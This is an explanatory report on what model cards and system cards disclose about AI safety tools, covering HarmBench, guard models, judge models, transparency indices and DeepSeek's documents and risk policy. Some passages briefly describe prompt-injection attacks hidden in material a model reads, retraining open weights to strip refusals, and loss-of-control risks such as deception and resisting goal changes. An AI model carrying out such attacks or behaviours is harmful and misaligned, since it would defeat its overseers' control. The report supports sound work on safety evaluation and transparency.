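# What model cards reveal about the safety tools AI developers use

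## What is a model card, and what counts as using a safety tool?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model. It describes the model, its intended uses, its test results and its limits. For the large language models behind chatbots, the card is often the first place an outsider can look up how the developer tried to make the model safe, including which harmful requests it tested, what data it trained the model on and which filters it added to the product. Many of the tools for this work are free. Universities, non-profit groups and companies in the United States and China release test sets, classifiers and attack software that any developer can download without having to tell anyone.

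Openly released safety tools let American and Chinese developers cooperate without a treaty or a meeting. An American laboratory that releases a good test for dangerous answers may make Chinese models safer, and a Chinese laboratory may do the same for American ones. A funder deciding whether to pay for more of these tools would want to know about uptake, meaning actual use by a developer, in the other country, because nobody can tell what the cooperation has achieved without seeing whether the existing tools are used.

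### The card and its relatives

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a one- to two-page record to accompany any trained model. Most of the team worked at Google, and they presented the paper in January 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT. They were worried about bias. Commercial face-analysis software made more errors on darker-skinned women, and researchers had discovered this only after companies were using the software. So the proposed card broke test results down by group. It had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments.

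Mitchell and colleagues gave safety measures in today's sense one line, a prompt under "ethical considerations" about the developer's strategies for reducing risk. They did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, accepted that details of training data might have to be left out, and warned that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. This was reasonable for a smile detector, but it left language-model developers with a form that has a place for test datasets and no place for the filter, the attack software or the model that graded the answers.

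Hugging Face, the website where many developers post models for download, defines the model card in its *Model Cards* documentation as the README file in a model's folder. The file is ordinary text, with a header of machine-readable fields such as the licence, base model and datasets. The "datasets" field is for training data, so a safety test that a developer ran but did not train on does not belong there. A separate field holds test results and can name their source. In Hugging Face's example, the source is a public leaderboard and the score is for Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. The card is optional, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*.

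A system card covers the product and its safeguards as well as the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from the way data, model and product interact, and not from the model alone. It adds that businesses running whole systems cannot rely on model cards only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 begins with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. System cards have also grown longer. The card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages by the count of Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, ran to 244, according to an online guide headed *Overview*.

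A technical report is a developer's paper on how it built and tested a model, usually published without peer review. Developers use these labels loosely. Google split its account of Gemini 3 Pro across a short model card, a report on severe risks and a methodology supplement. Samadi notes that some of the supplement's scores for rival models are the rivals' own figures. Developers also emphasize different topics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared documents from five American developers and found that xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta concentrated on environmental footprint, safeguards and fine-tuning, among other things.

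A single release can have two "model cards" that share almost no content. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models under the name gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is a long paper covering a filter on the training data, training to refuse, jailbreak tests, a bias test, and an experiment in which staff deliberately retrained the larger model to be dangerous. The README on the *gpt-oss-120b* download page on Hugging Face also calls itself a model card, but it is a file of about seven kilobytes on installing, running and fine-tuning the model. Its header lists a licence, a task, a software library and one tag. It has no section on safety, though it links to the paper. Anyone who surveyed only Hugging Face pages would record OpenAI as having reported nothing about safety for this model.

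### Open weights and hosted services

OpenAI called the longer document a model card "rather than a system card" because other people would build the systems that use the gpt-oss models. These models have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run them. Open-weight releases usually include only the weights, without the training code or data, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. In a hosted service, the developer keeps the model on its own machines, and people reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can then filter what users send and what the model returns.

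How a developer offers a model, as downloadable weights or as a hosted service, determines which safety tools its card could mention. Downloaded weights do not include the safeguards around the developer's service. OpenAI warns that attackers can retrain open weights to remove the refusals, that it cannot then revoke access, and that businesses may have to add their own safeguards to match those in its hosted products. Even for a hosted model, test results may not reflect the product's safeguards. Anthropic (2026) notes in its Transparency Hub summaries that its tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 as an agent mostly measure the model without the extra safeguards in its products. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, both releases weights and runs a service, and it puts a filter around the service that it calls a risk control system.

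### What the tools do

A guard model is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page presents it as a companion to the Llama 4 models. Llama Guard 4 outputs the text "safe", or "unsafe" with a list of the categories violated, according to project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's card. The obvious use for a guard model is in deployment, where it checks what passes between the user and the chatbot. A developer can also use one to filter training text by removing whatever it flags.

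Safety datasets are collections of prompts or labelled answers. BeaverTails, from Peking University, holds more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled across 14 categories of harm. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) explains that its makers meant it for training models to prefer safe answers, but uses it only for testing. *ThinkGuard* (2025) uses it both as the main source of training data for a guard model and to test that model.

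Red-teaming tools generate or run adversarial prompts, mostly at the testing stage. Gray Swan, an AI security company, trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models. It hides instructions in the material the model reads while it works. Anthropic reports that, on coding tasks, 58% of the attacker's attempts succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 and fewer than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. Some similar tools are free, such as the software released with *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences.

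A judge model usually then decides whether each answer was harmful, since there can be thousands to check. Anthropic has one Claude model grade another on political even-handedness. OpenAI used grading models that its card does not name. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used two guard models as judges, Llama Guard to count unsafe answers and WildGuard, an open model with seven billion parameters, to count refusals. The same model can therefore serve as a guard or a judge. If a card mentions Llama Guard but not its role, readers can't tell whether it protects users or was only used to grade test answers.

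### Six levels of use

The same trouble affects the word "use" itself. A developer may stand in any of these relations to a tool:

| Level of use | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cited | The developer mentions the tool and reports no result from it |
| Scored by a third party | Someone else ran the tool on the developer's model |
| Run | The developer ran the tool itself, as released |
| Run with changes | The developer swapped the prompts, the language, the judge or the scoring rule |
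| Used in training | The tool's data, labels or attacks shaped the model's weights |
| Deployed | The tool works in the live service, on real users' traffic |

HarmBench can be followed through all six. Its makers, at American universities, Microsoft and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote 510 descriptions of harmful behaviour, 400 in text and 110 involving images. An attack method turns each behaviour into test prompts, the model under test answers, and a classifier decides whether the answer exhibits the behaviour. The result is an attack success rate:

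$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the behaviour, *g* is the attack method that produced the *N* prompts *x*, and *f* is the model, which generates *T* tokens (word fragments) in reply. The classifier *c* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Citing a tool takes the least effort. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench's categories, classifier and training method in some detail, but writing such a description doesn't require running any software. A citation in a developer's bibliography is no better evidence that the developer used the tool.

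Scores published by third parties are easier to misread, because the developer's name appears beside the number. *RealGuard* (2026) lists HarmBench F1 scores of 84.81 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 86.68 for a version of Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard model. (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms; 100 is perfect.) These scores do not show that Meta ran HarmBench. A paper may also repeat an earlier score instead of running the test again. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives 86.7 for the same Qwen3Guard model and marks the figure as Alibaba's own. The two papers' scores differ by about a point on another test, XSTest, which suggests that *RealGuard* did run the model itself.

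For guard models, "HarmBench" in those tables means a set of 602 finished prompt-and-response pairs, as *FanarGuard* (2025) describes it, which the model must label correctly. The original test of the same name involves attacking a model, so it measures a different skill.

Alibaba is a clear case of a Chinese developer using an American safety tool. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) includes HarmBench and several other American test sets among its English tests. Those tests evaluated the guard model, so they don't show how Alibaba tests its chatbots. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open American language model, lists HarmBench among the safety tests run on the language model itself during development. DeepSeek also reported HarmBench results for a language model in the safety report it published in *Nature* in September 2025.

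A developer can change every symbol in the formula. *Safety for Whom?* kept HarmBench's prompts but replaced its classifier with Llama Guard and WildGuard. The length of the reply, *T*, also matters. Mazeika and colleagues found that it could shift success rates by up to 30% under the cruder scoring of earlier papers, and fixed it at 512 tokens. OpenAI made larger changes to another public test, StrongReject. It inserted known jailbreaks into prompts from its own safety tests and scored the answers with its own graders, so its StrongReject scores and other developers' scores come from different tests.

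Developers could use a benchmark to train a model as well as to measure it. HarmBench includes a training method in which attacks keep adapting to the model while it learns to refuse them. Mazeika and colleagues allow developers to tune on 100 of the benchmark's 510 behaviours, but not on the other 410. A company that trained on all 510 would have made fuller use of HarmBench than one that only ran it, but its score would be less meaningful.

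HarmBench's classifiers can be deployed as safety filters, unlike its list of behaviours. *FanarGuard*, a paper on a safety filter for Arabic, tested the two classifiers as filters on five English test sets. The better one averaged 0.76 out of 1, with 0.87 on HarmBench's own material and 0.61 on WildGuard's. This offline comparison shows that a company could deploy the classifier for its users, but not whether any company has.

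One possible case of a US developer using a Chinese safety tool is unclear because the source omits the level of use. *ThinkGuard* states that earlier work "such as LLaMA Guard 2" had used BeaverTails, which would mean that Meta used a dataset from Beijing, but it does not specify whether Meta trained on the data or tested with it. *TRACE* (2026), which lists the training data of a dozen or so guard models, gives only Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and in-house data for Llama Guard 2. *ThinkGuard* also includes HH-RLHF among the works that used BeaverTails, although HH-RLHF dates from 2022, a year before BeaverTails came out. Meta may have tested with BeaverTails, trained on it and counted it as in-house data, or done neither.

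## How thin are the safety sections of model cards?

Nearly every popular open-weight model has a card, and most cards mention safety, but few describe a safety test well enough for anyone else to repeat it. Since late 2025, researchers have surveyed the cards by counting words, checking topics off a list and asking experts for grades. None set out to count how many developers name their guard models, safety datasets or judge models, so a good score doesn't show which tools a developer used.

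### What the cards contain

In 2024 Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Chae and colleagues, it found notable gaps in how the cards described models' limits and evaluation. The analysis covered far more cards than the newer surveys do, but it predates DeepSeek-R1 and most other models now in use.

Chae and colleagues took the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

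| On the Hugging Face page | Models (of 500) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The 75.2% is the share of cards that have a place for safety information, however little the developer put there. An acceptable use policy lists what users may not do with a model. Alibaba has published one for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so counting it would have raised the share of models with a policy from about 21% to about 40%. Anyone who relied on the cards and licences would miss the policy for nearly half of the models known to have one.

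*AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, also measured depth by marking each of 11 topics in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, mentioned only or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test metrics. About 65% had something on safety evaluation and about 60% had something on bias, but these entries were often superficial, so the shortfall is mostly in depth. The paper describes safety topics as often appearing in fewer than half of the cards, but in its own figures this is true only of interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, which appeared in about 20%.

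Even finding the safety material takes work, because developers name their sections differently. The Atlas team counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage, 52 for evaluation and 38 for training. A reader who looked only under a heading such as "Safety" would miss any safety test the developer filed under evaluation.

Chae and colleagues call many of the cards' safety claims "non-operational". A typical card includes a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", but omits the test procedure, the failures the developer saw and the kinds of attack that weaken the safeguards. A business can't tell from this how the model handles role-play or a request that escalates over several messages. Naming a test would help a good deal, because the business could then run it.

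They also complain about missing provenance. Developers often train a model on text from another model, or on another model's judgements of which answer is better, but they rarely disclose this in any standard way on their cards. People who build on the model then can't tell whether its style of refusing came from its developer or from an earlier system. The same gap would hide one of the more important ways developers use safety tools. If a Chinese developer used an American guard model to label its training answers, the guard model would have helped shape the new model's refusals, but the developer could easily leave it off the card. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose has lines for upstream models, benchmarks and the judge model.

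### Counting safety words

Chae and colleagues measured coverage by searching the cards for keywords. They used 12 categories of risk from guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with a list of words for each. A model counted toward a category if its documentation contained at least one of the words. Information security was the most common category, with 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with 256 and harmful bias with 183.

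The word list probably explains why half of the most popular open models appear to come with information about weapons of mass destruction. The keywords for weapons include every word that begins with "capabilit", and such words appear in almost any description of a language model. "Environment" counts toward environmental impact and "synthetic" toward obscene and abusive content. For example, the invented sentence "Trained on synthetic data, this model shows strong capabilities in coding environments" contains nothing about safety. It would still count toward four of the 12 categories, these three and information security, because "capabilities" is also a keyword for the latter.

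The keyword score can just as easily err in the opposite direction. A card consisting only of the sentence "We trained on BeaverTails, filtered with Llama Guard and scored the answers with WildGuard" would score zero because it contains none of the keywords. Yet it names three safety tools and gives the role of each, so an outsider would learn more about uptake from it than from most cards.

Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords, while cards for Qwen models contained few. Documentation for models from DeepSeek and Mistral, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss, ranged from sparse to extensive. Grouping the cards by the similarity of their text largely sorted them by developer. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² below 0.01).

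General words such as "capabilities" raise every company's keyword count, so they don't obviously explain why Qwen's is low. Card length might explain it, since a longer card has more chances to contain a keyword. Still, the finding that habits differ by company seems sound, so an average across 500 models is a poor guide to what any one company discloses. User demand also does not appear to push developers toward fuller cards.

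The survey also covers only each model's Hugging Face page. The safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, for example, are in a separate paper, so a keyword count for such a model reflects where the developer put the information as much as whether it disclosed any.

### Checking topics off a list

The second half of *AI Transparency Atlas* covers more than the README. For each item on a checklist, software searched the web for model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models read the results and voted on whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

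The checklist gives safety a lot of weight. Safety evaluation makes up 25% of the total, critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks 20%, and training data 15%. Within safety evaluation, the points are as follows:

| Item | Points (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Disallowed content | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 4 |
| Hallucinations | 4 |
| Deception | 4 |
| Fairness and bias | 3 |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 2 |
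| Adversarial robustness | 2 |
| Refusals | 1 |
| Red-teaming results | 1 |

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80% overall in the paper, while most providers scored below 60%. Together, the models lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety, which falls under critical risks. Each item is worth four points per model, so these losses are equivalent to 37, 31 and 29 models receiving no credit.

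The paper and the project's website do not quite match. The paper mentions 23 checklist items, while its own table has 36. It also promises lower marks for superficial entries. The *AI Transparency Atlas* website, as it stood in April 2026, covered 48 models and gave full points for any item that was present and none for an item that was absent. These were its safety-evaluation scores for the first eight models:

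| Model | Developer | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 100% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 72% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 44% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 16% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the only Chinese model among the eight, has the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5 in six of the checklist's eight sections, including model details, training data and intended use. It scores lower only in the two safety sections, which are safety evaluation and critical risks (55% against GPT-5's 80%). However, "absent" means only that the search found nothing relevant, so a failed search gets the same zero as an empty document.

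A developer can score 100% without naming a single tool. One that reports only that its model refused 97% of jailbreak attempts in an internal test would earn the same four points for jailbreaks as one that also names HarmBench, the classifier and the attack methods. The checklist would not deduct points for the unnamed grading models in OpenAI's gpt-oss card. It has no separate item for guard models, which would presumably fall under "risk mitigation", a single item on which all eight models have full marks.

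The only benchmark named in the checklist is BBQ, a public test of social bias, which appears as an example under fairness. Elsewhere the paper recommends that developers report their main benchmarks with "exact benchmark names", but it does not score them on whether they do.

A very informative document can also score low. A card with only a HarmBench result and the name of its judge model might earn just the four points for jailbreaks, or 16%, the same score as Qwen3-Max.

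### Chinese and American developers compared

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM led with 95. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while the American companies xAI and Midjourney share last place with 14. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

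American companies scored higher on average than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about usage, impact and accountability after release. But the scores don't split simply into open American companies and secretive Chinese ones. Wan and colleagues give an average of 30 for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, which implies that Meta scored about the same as DeepSeek. Cooperation also mattered, since companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher. The index team had to compile the reports for DeepSeek and Alibaba, as it did for Anthropic and xAI.

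The index and the Atlas disagree about some companies. xAI is at the bottom of the index but among the leaders in the Atlas. This is partly because they assessed different models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Grok 3 for xAI and o3 for OpenAI. The index also spreads its points over many subjects besides safety. But the Atlas also seems more generous, accepting a mention where the index requires usable detail. GPT-5 gets 14 of the Atlas's 15 points for model details, which is possible only with full credit for the four-point item on architecture. In the index, OpenAI earned nothing for basic model information, a category that includes size and architecture.

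Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose that they tested for risks, but often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer only ran a benchmark or also trained on it. The indicators on training data are also unlikely to reveal safety datasets, because they cover the top five sources for each way of acquiring data. BeaverTails is small compared with the text that goes into a large model, so it would rarely make such a list.

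For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. The table shows two of these grades alongside results from HELM Safety, a set of five public tests that Stanford runs on companies' models. HELM Safety scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

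| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Risk assessment | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | 0.96 |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | 0.97 |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C+ | 0.87 |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | not available |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | 0.81 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | 0.98 |
| xAI | US | F | D- | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | 0.80 |
| Mistral | France | F | F | 0.67 |

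The risk-assessment grade depends heavily on what developers publish. The institute looked for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. For DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.5 Max, it recorded "Not Mentioned" in all five. American documents had gaps too; OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, for instance, had nothing on manipulation.

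A model can score well on safety tests even when its documentation is thin. A Qwen model has the highest HELM Safety score, though its developer got an F for risk assessment. Z.ai also got an F, but its GLM 5.1 came first on AIR-Bench with 0.94, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.93. AIR-Bench, another test on Stanford's leaderboards, has 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies. DeepSeek V4 did worse, with 0.78 on AIR-Bench and 0.80 on HELM Safety. On HarmBench, one of the five tests in HELM Safety, it scored 0.68, against 0.99 for the Qwen model.

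Alibaba and Z.ai must have done something to make their models refuse harmful requests, but the grades don't show what. The HarmBench figures don't either, because they are third-party scores. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor safety work.

### Where a tool's name could turn up

The surveys differ most in how much they cover beyond the README, which determines whether they could detect a tool's name.

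| Survey | What it read | Does it record tool names? |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Hugging Face cards of 500 models | No; it counts general safety words |
| *AI Transparency Atlas*, card sample | 100 Hugging Face cards | No; it marks topics |
| *AI Transparency Atlas*, model scores | Cards, technical reports, blogs and code pages for 50 models | No; BBQ appears as an example |
| Wan and colleagues | Company reports and public information on 13 companies | Not in the total score; the reports behind it may contain some |
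| Future of Life Institute | Public documents on nine companies, plus a survey that five answered | In the evidence, for some tests; not in the grade |

The Future of Life Institute comes closest, because it published the evidence it gave to the experts. That evidence shows that a developer can name its tests and still get a low grade. For xAI's Grok 4.1, it lists four tests: WMDP on hazardous knowledge, VCT on virology, CyBench on hacking, and MASK on lying under pressure. This list is useful for tracing the use of public tests, but xAI got a D- for risk assessment. The reviewers objected to weak testing methods and the lack of data on automated AI research.

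Z.ai is a similar case. Its technical report for GLM-5 names CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find flaws in real software, on page 23 and gives a score of 43.2%. The institute noted the score but did not count it, because Z.ai had reported it as an achievement and not as part of a risk assessment. That is a fair decision for grading safety practice, but it leaves out a useful fact for tracking which developers use the test, since publishing the score disclosed that Z.ai had run it.

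These evidence sheets mostly cover tests for dangerous capabilities. They have no row for the guard model in a developer's service, the dataset used to train its refusals or the model that judged its answers. "Not Mentioned" beside DeepSeek V4 therefore means the institute found no dangerous-capability tests in DeepSeek's documents. DeepSeek could still have used other safety tools, and readers would need to check its own reports and cards for them.

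## What do DeepSeek's own reports and cards say about safety tools?

DeepSeek disclosed the most about its safety testing in its first language-model paper, from January 2024, which has a safety section with two test sets, one of them public. The model cards it published in April 2026 have no safety section and name no safety tool. DeepSeek issued all the documents below without outside review, unlike the safety report it later published in *Nature*.

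| Document | Date | Outside safety tools, methods or frameworks named | Level of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM paper | January 2024 | Do-Not-Answer | Run |
| V2 report | May 2024 | None | |
| V3 report | December 2024 | RewardBench, which is partly a safety test | Run |
| | | Constitutional AI | Used in training |
| R1 preprint, first version | January 2025 | None | |
| V3.2 report | December 2025 | None | |
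| V3.2 and V4 model cards | April 2026 | None | |
| V4.1-Flash announcement | September 2026 | None | |
| Systemic risk policy | December 2026 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | Cited |

### The reports of 2024

DeepSeek LLM was a pair of open-weight models, the larger with 67 billion parameters. To test the larger model's chat version, DeepSeek had a team of 20 specialists write 2,400 questions about discrimination, violations of other people's rights, trade secrets and intellectual property, illegal conduct, and other safety problems. Some questions used role-play or leading premises, or stretched over several turns of conversation. Human reviewers, not a judge model, marked each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek counted refusals as safe, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

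DeepSeek also ran Do-Not-Answer, a public set of 939 prompts that a responsible model should decline, compiled by researchers in Abu Dhabi and Melbourne. Its model scored 97.8 out of 100, against 97.7 for ChatGPT and 96.5 for GPT-4. DeepSeek calculated its own score with the dataset's official code and copied the other two from the paper that introduced the dataset. Its lead over ChatGPT amounts to about one prompt, so the ranking means little. The passage is still about the best evidence of uptake that a developer's paper can offer, because DeepSeek names the tool, explains how it ran it and reports the result. It shows a Chinese developer using a safety tool from abroad, though not one from the United States.

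The same paper reports that about 300,000 of the 1.5 million examples used to fine-tune the model were about safety. DeepSeek did not say where these examples came from. They could include public safety datasets, or DeepSeek's staff could have written all of them.

The V2 report, published four months later, gives the same split, with 1.2 million examples for helpfulness and 300,000 for safety. It also describes a new reward model for safety, which scores the model's answers during training so that the model learns to give higher-scoring ones. DeepSeek built its reward models from V2's own chat version, so it apparently did not use an outside guard model such as Llama Guard for this. It didn't disclose who or what labelled the safety examples that the reward model learned from, and it reported no safety test of the finished model.

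One passage in V2's report suggests why a Chinese developer might distrust an American test. DeepSeek had filtered contentious material out of the training text, including values tied to particular regional cultures. V2 then did worse than its rivals on the moral questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test written in the United States. DeepSeek had three people answer 420 of these questions independently, and they often disagreed with one another and with the official answers. DeepSeek concluded that the questions mainly reflected American values. MMLU isn't a safety dataset, but many safety datasets also depend on someone's judgement of which answer is acceptable. The same objection could lead a developer to write its own test, or to run a foreign one without publishing the score.

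V3's report, from December 2024, has no section on safety, but two pieces of American safety work appear under other headings. DeepSeek used RewardBench, a test from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, to see how well V3 could judge answers. RewardBench presents two answers to the same prompt and checks whether the model prefers the better one. One of its four main parts is about safety and takes some of its prompts from Do-Not-Answer and from XSTest, a test for needless refusals. DeepSeek therefore ran V3 on material from both datasets, though it had no reason to name them. The safety score measures whether V3 can recognise a safe answer, and V3 could do well on it while still giving unsafe answers itself.

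The other piece is Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022. A model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements replace some of the human feedback used in training. DeepSeek wrote that it had used the approach for general questions, where no simple rule can check the answer, with V3's own votes as the feedback. This is a high level of use for American safety research, since it shaped V3's weights. But DeepSeek reported better performance in subjective evaluations, which need not concern harm. Constitutional AI is also a published idea rather than a download, so a funder who wanted to know whether released American software or data had reached China could not count it.

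### R1 and V3.2

The first version of the preprint on R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, appeared in January 2025 and has only a few remarks on safety. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek checked R1's whole response for harmful content, including the reasoning that comes before the answer, but checked only the final summary for helpfulness. The preprint doesn't identify the model or the people who did the checking, or the prompts they used.

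DeepSeek also blamed safety training for R1 scoring lower than V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, because the training had made R1 refuse some of the questions. It wrote that R1 would have scored above 70% without that training. The preprint therefore has a figure for how much safety training reduced accuracy, but none for how much safer it made the model. The remark does establish that DeepSeek trained R1 for safety, even though the preprint has no safety section.

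The V3.2 report of December 2025 describes a more efficient attention mechanism, larger-scale reinforcement learning and synthetic tasks for training agents. Its tests cover reasoning, coding and the use of tools such as search engines. For general tasks, DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a reward model that grades each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. These rubrics could easily include a line on harm, but the report does not discuss whether they do.

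DeepSeek's safety disclosures shrank during 2024, before R1 brought the company wide attention. The decline was steepest for evaluation, where DeepSeek went from reporting scores on two safety test sets to reporting none within four months. Brief descriptions of safety training continued into 2025.

### The model cards of April 2026

DeepSeek now also publishes formal model cards, separate from its README files on Hugging Face. They are on its *Transparency* page, along with release dates and technical reports. In April 2026, the page listed only V3.2 and V4, not earlier models such as R1.

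The V4 card, which DeepSeek (2026) published three days after releasing the model, has five parts: general information, model properties, distribution and licences, use, and data. It resembles the form the European Union asks developers to use to document general-purpose models. The card has no part for tests, so it omits V4's mathematics and coding scores as well as any safety results. It refers readers to a different "model card" on Hugging Face for hardware and software requirements.

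The card would still register in a keyword survey like the one by Chae and colleagues, because it contains the word "capabilities".

DeepSeek entered "N/A" beside "Model dependencies" for V4, but this may not rule out reliance on other models, including guard models and judge models. DeepSeek (2026) also entered "N/A" for V3.2, although the next page of that card explains that V3.2 differs from V3.1-Terminus, an earlier DeepSeek model, by a new attention mechanism introduced through "continued training". V3.2 plainly depends on earlier DeepSeek models, so DeepSeek must have understood the field more narrowly, perhaps as a question about other companies' models. Even then, a guard model that only filtered the training data, or a judge model that only scored test answers, might not count as a dependency.

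The data section is the only other place where a safety tool might appear. In the first of two training stages, the model learns from public web text and licensed data. DeepSeek says it screens this material for personal information and runs tests before using it, but the card doesn't mention screening for harmful content. In the second stage, the model learns from question-and-answer pairs that the research team produces "manually or automatically". A small portion of these may be based on what users typed.

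"Automatically" could mean that a model wrote the answers, chose the better of two, or removed the unsafe ones, and that model could be DeepSeek's own or someone else's. An open guard model or safety dataset would be most useful at these steps, but the wording is too general to be evidence for any of them. The data sections of the V3.2 and V4 cards are also identical, so they can't reflect any change in method between the two models.

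The card's section on use requires customers of the hosted service to follow DeepSeek's terms of service. It refers people who download the weights to the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence with no list of forbidden uses. The card doesn't mention the filter around the hosted service, although *Nature* had published DeepSeek's account of its risk control system seven months earlier. At least in this case, the omission reveals something about the template but very little about DeepSeek's safety work.

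### V4.1

The April V4 card was out of date by September. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash on 10 September and retired V4-Flash from the hosted service. It said that from 14 September, requests for V4-Pro would also go to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. Customers who requested V4-Pro would then receive a model that the card does not describe.

The announcement covers speed, price, memory use and benchmark results, but not safety testing. The tests it mentions by "multiple parties" compared performance, cost, speed and running time. The accompanying technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), is mainly about compressing the cache the model uses to handle long texts, and it opens with long chapters on architecture and infrastructure. DeepSeek released an update on 17 October. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) summarised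 it as better reasoning, coding, agent work and visual understanding. DeepSeek put the updated weights on Hugging Face under the same MIT licence.

### The systemic risk policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm from advanced models. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control includes models copying or improving themselves, deceiving people, seeking power or resisting changes to their goals, according to Zhao's (赵, 2026) Beijing News report, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*.

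ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model through its hosted service and whether to release the weights. The conditions for releasing weights depend on how the model compares with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. DeepSeek makes the comparison in each risk area and ignores overall benchmark rankings, since a model that is mediocre in general could still be the best at hacking.

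| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the committee |

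Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including security, legal, policy and product. DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that test a model must be independent of those that manage its release.

Zhao lists three questions that DeepSeek must answer before it releases a model: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to release a model's weights, it must also test the model without the hosted service's filters. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes this as a requirement for all open-weight candidates, so it applies in the lowest tier too.

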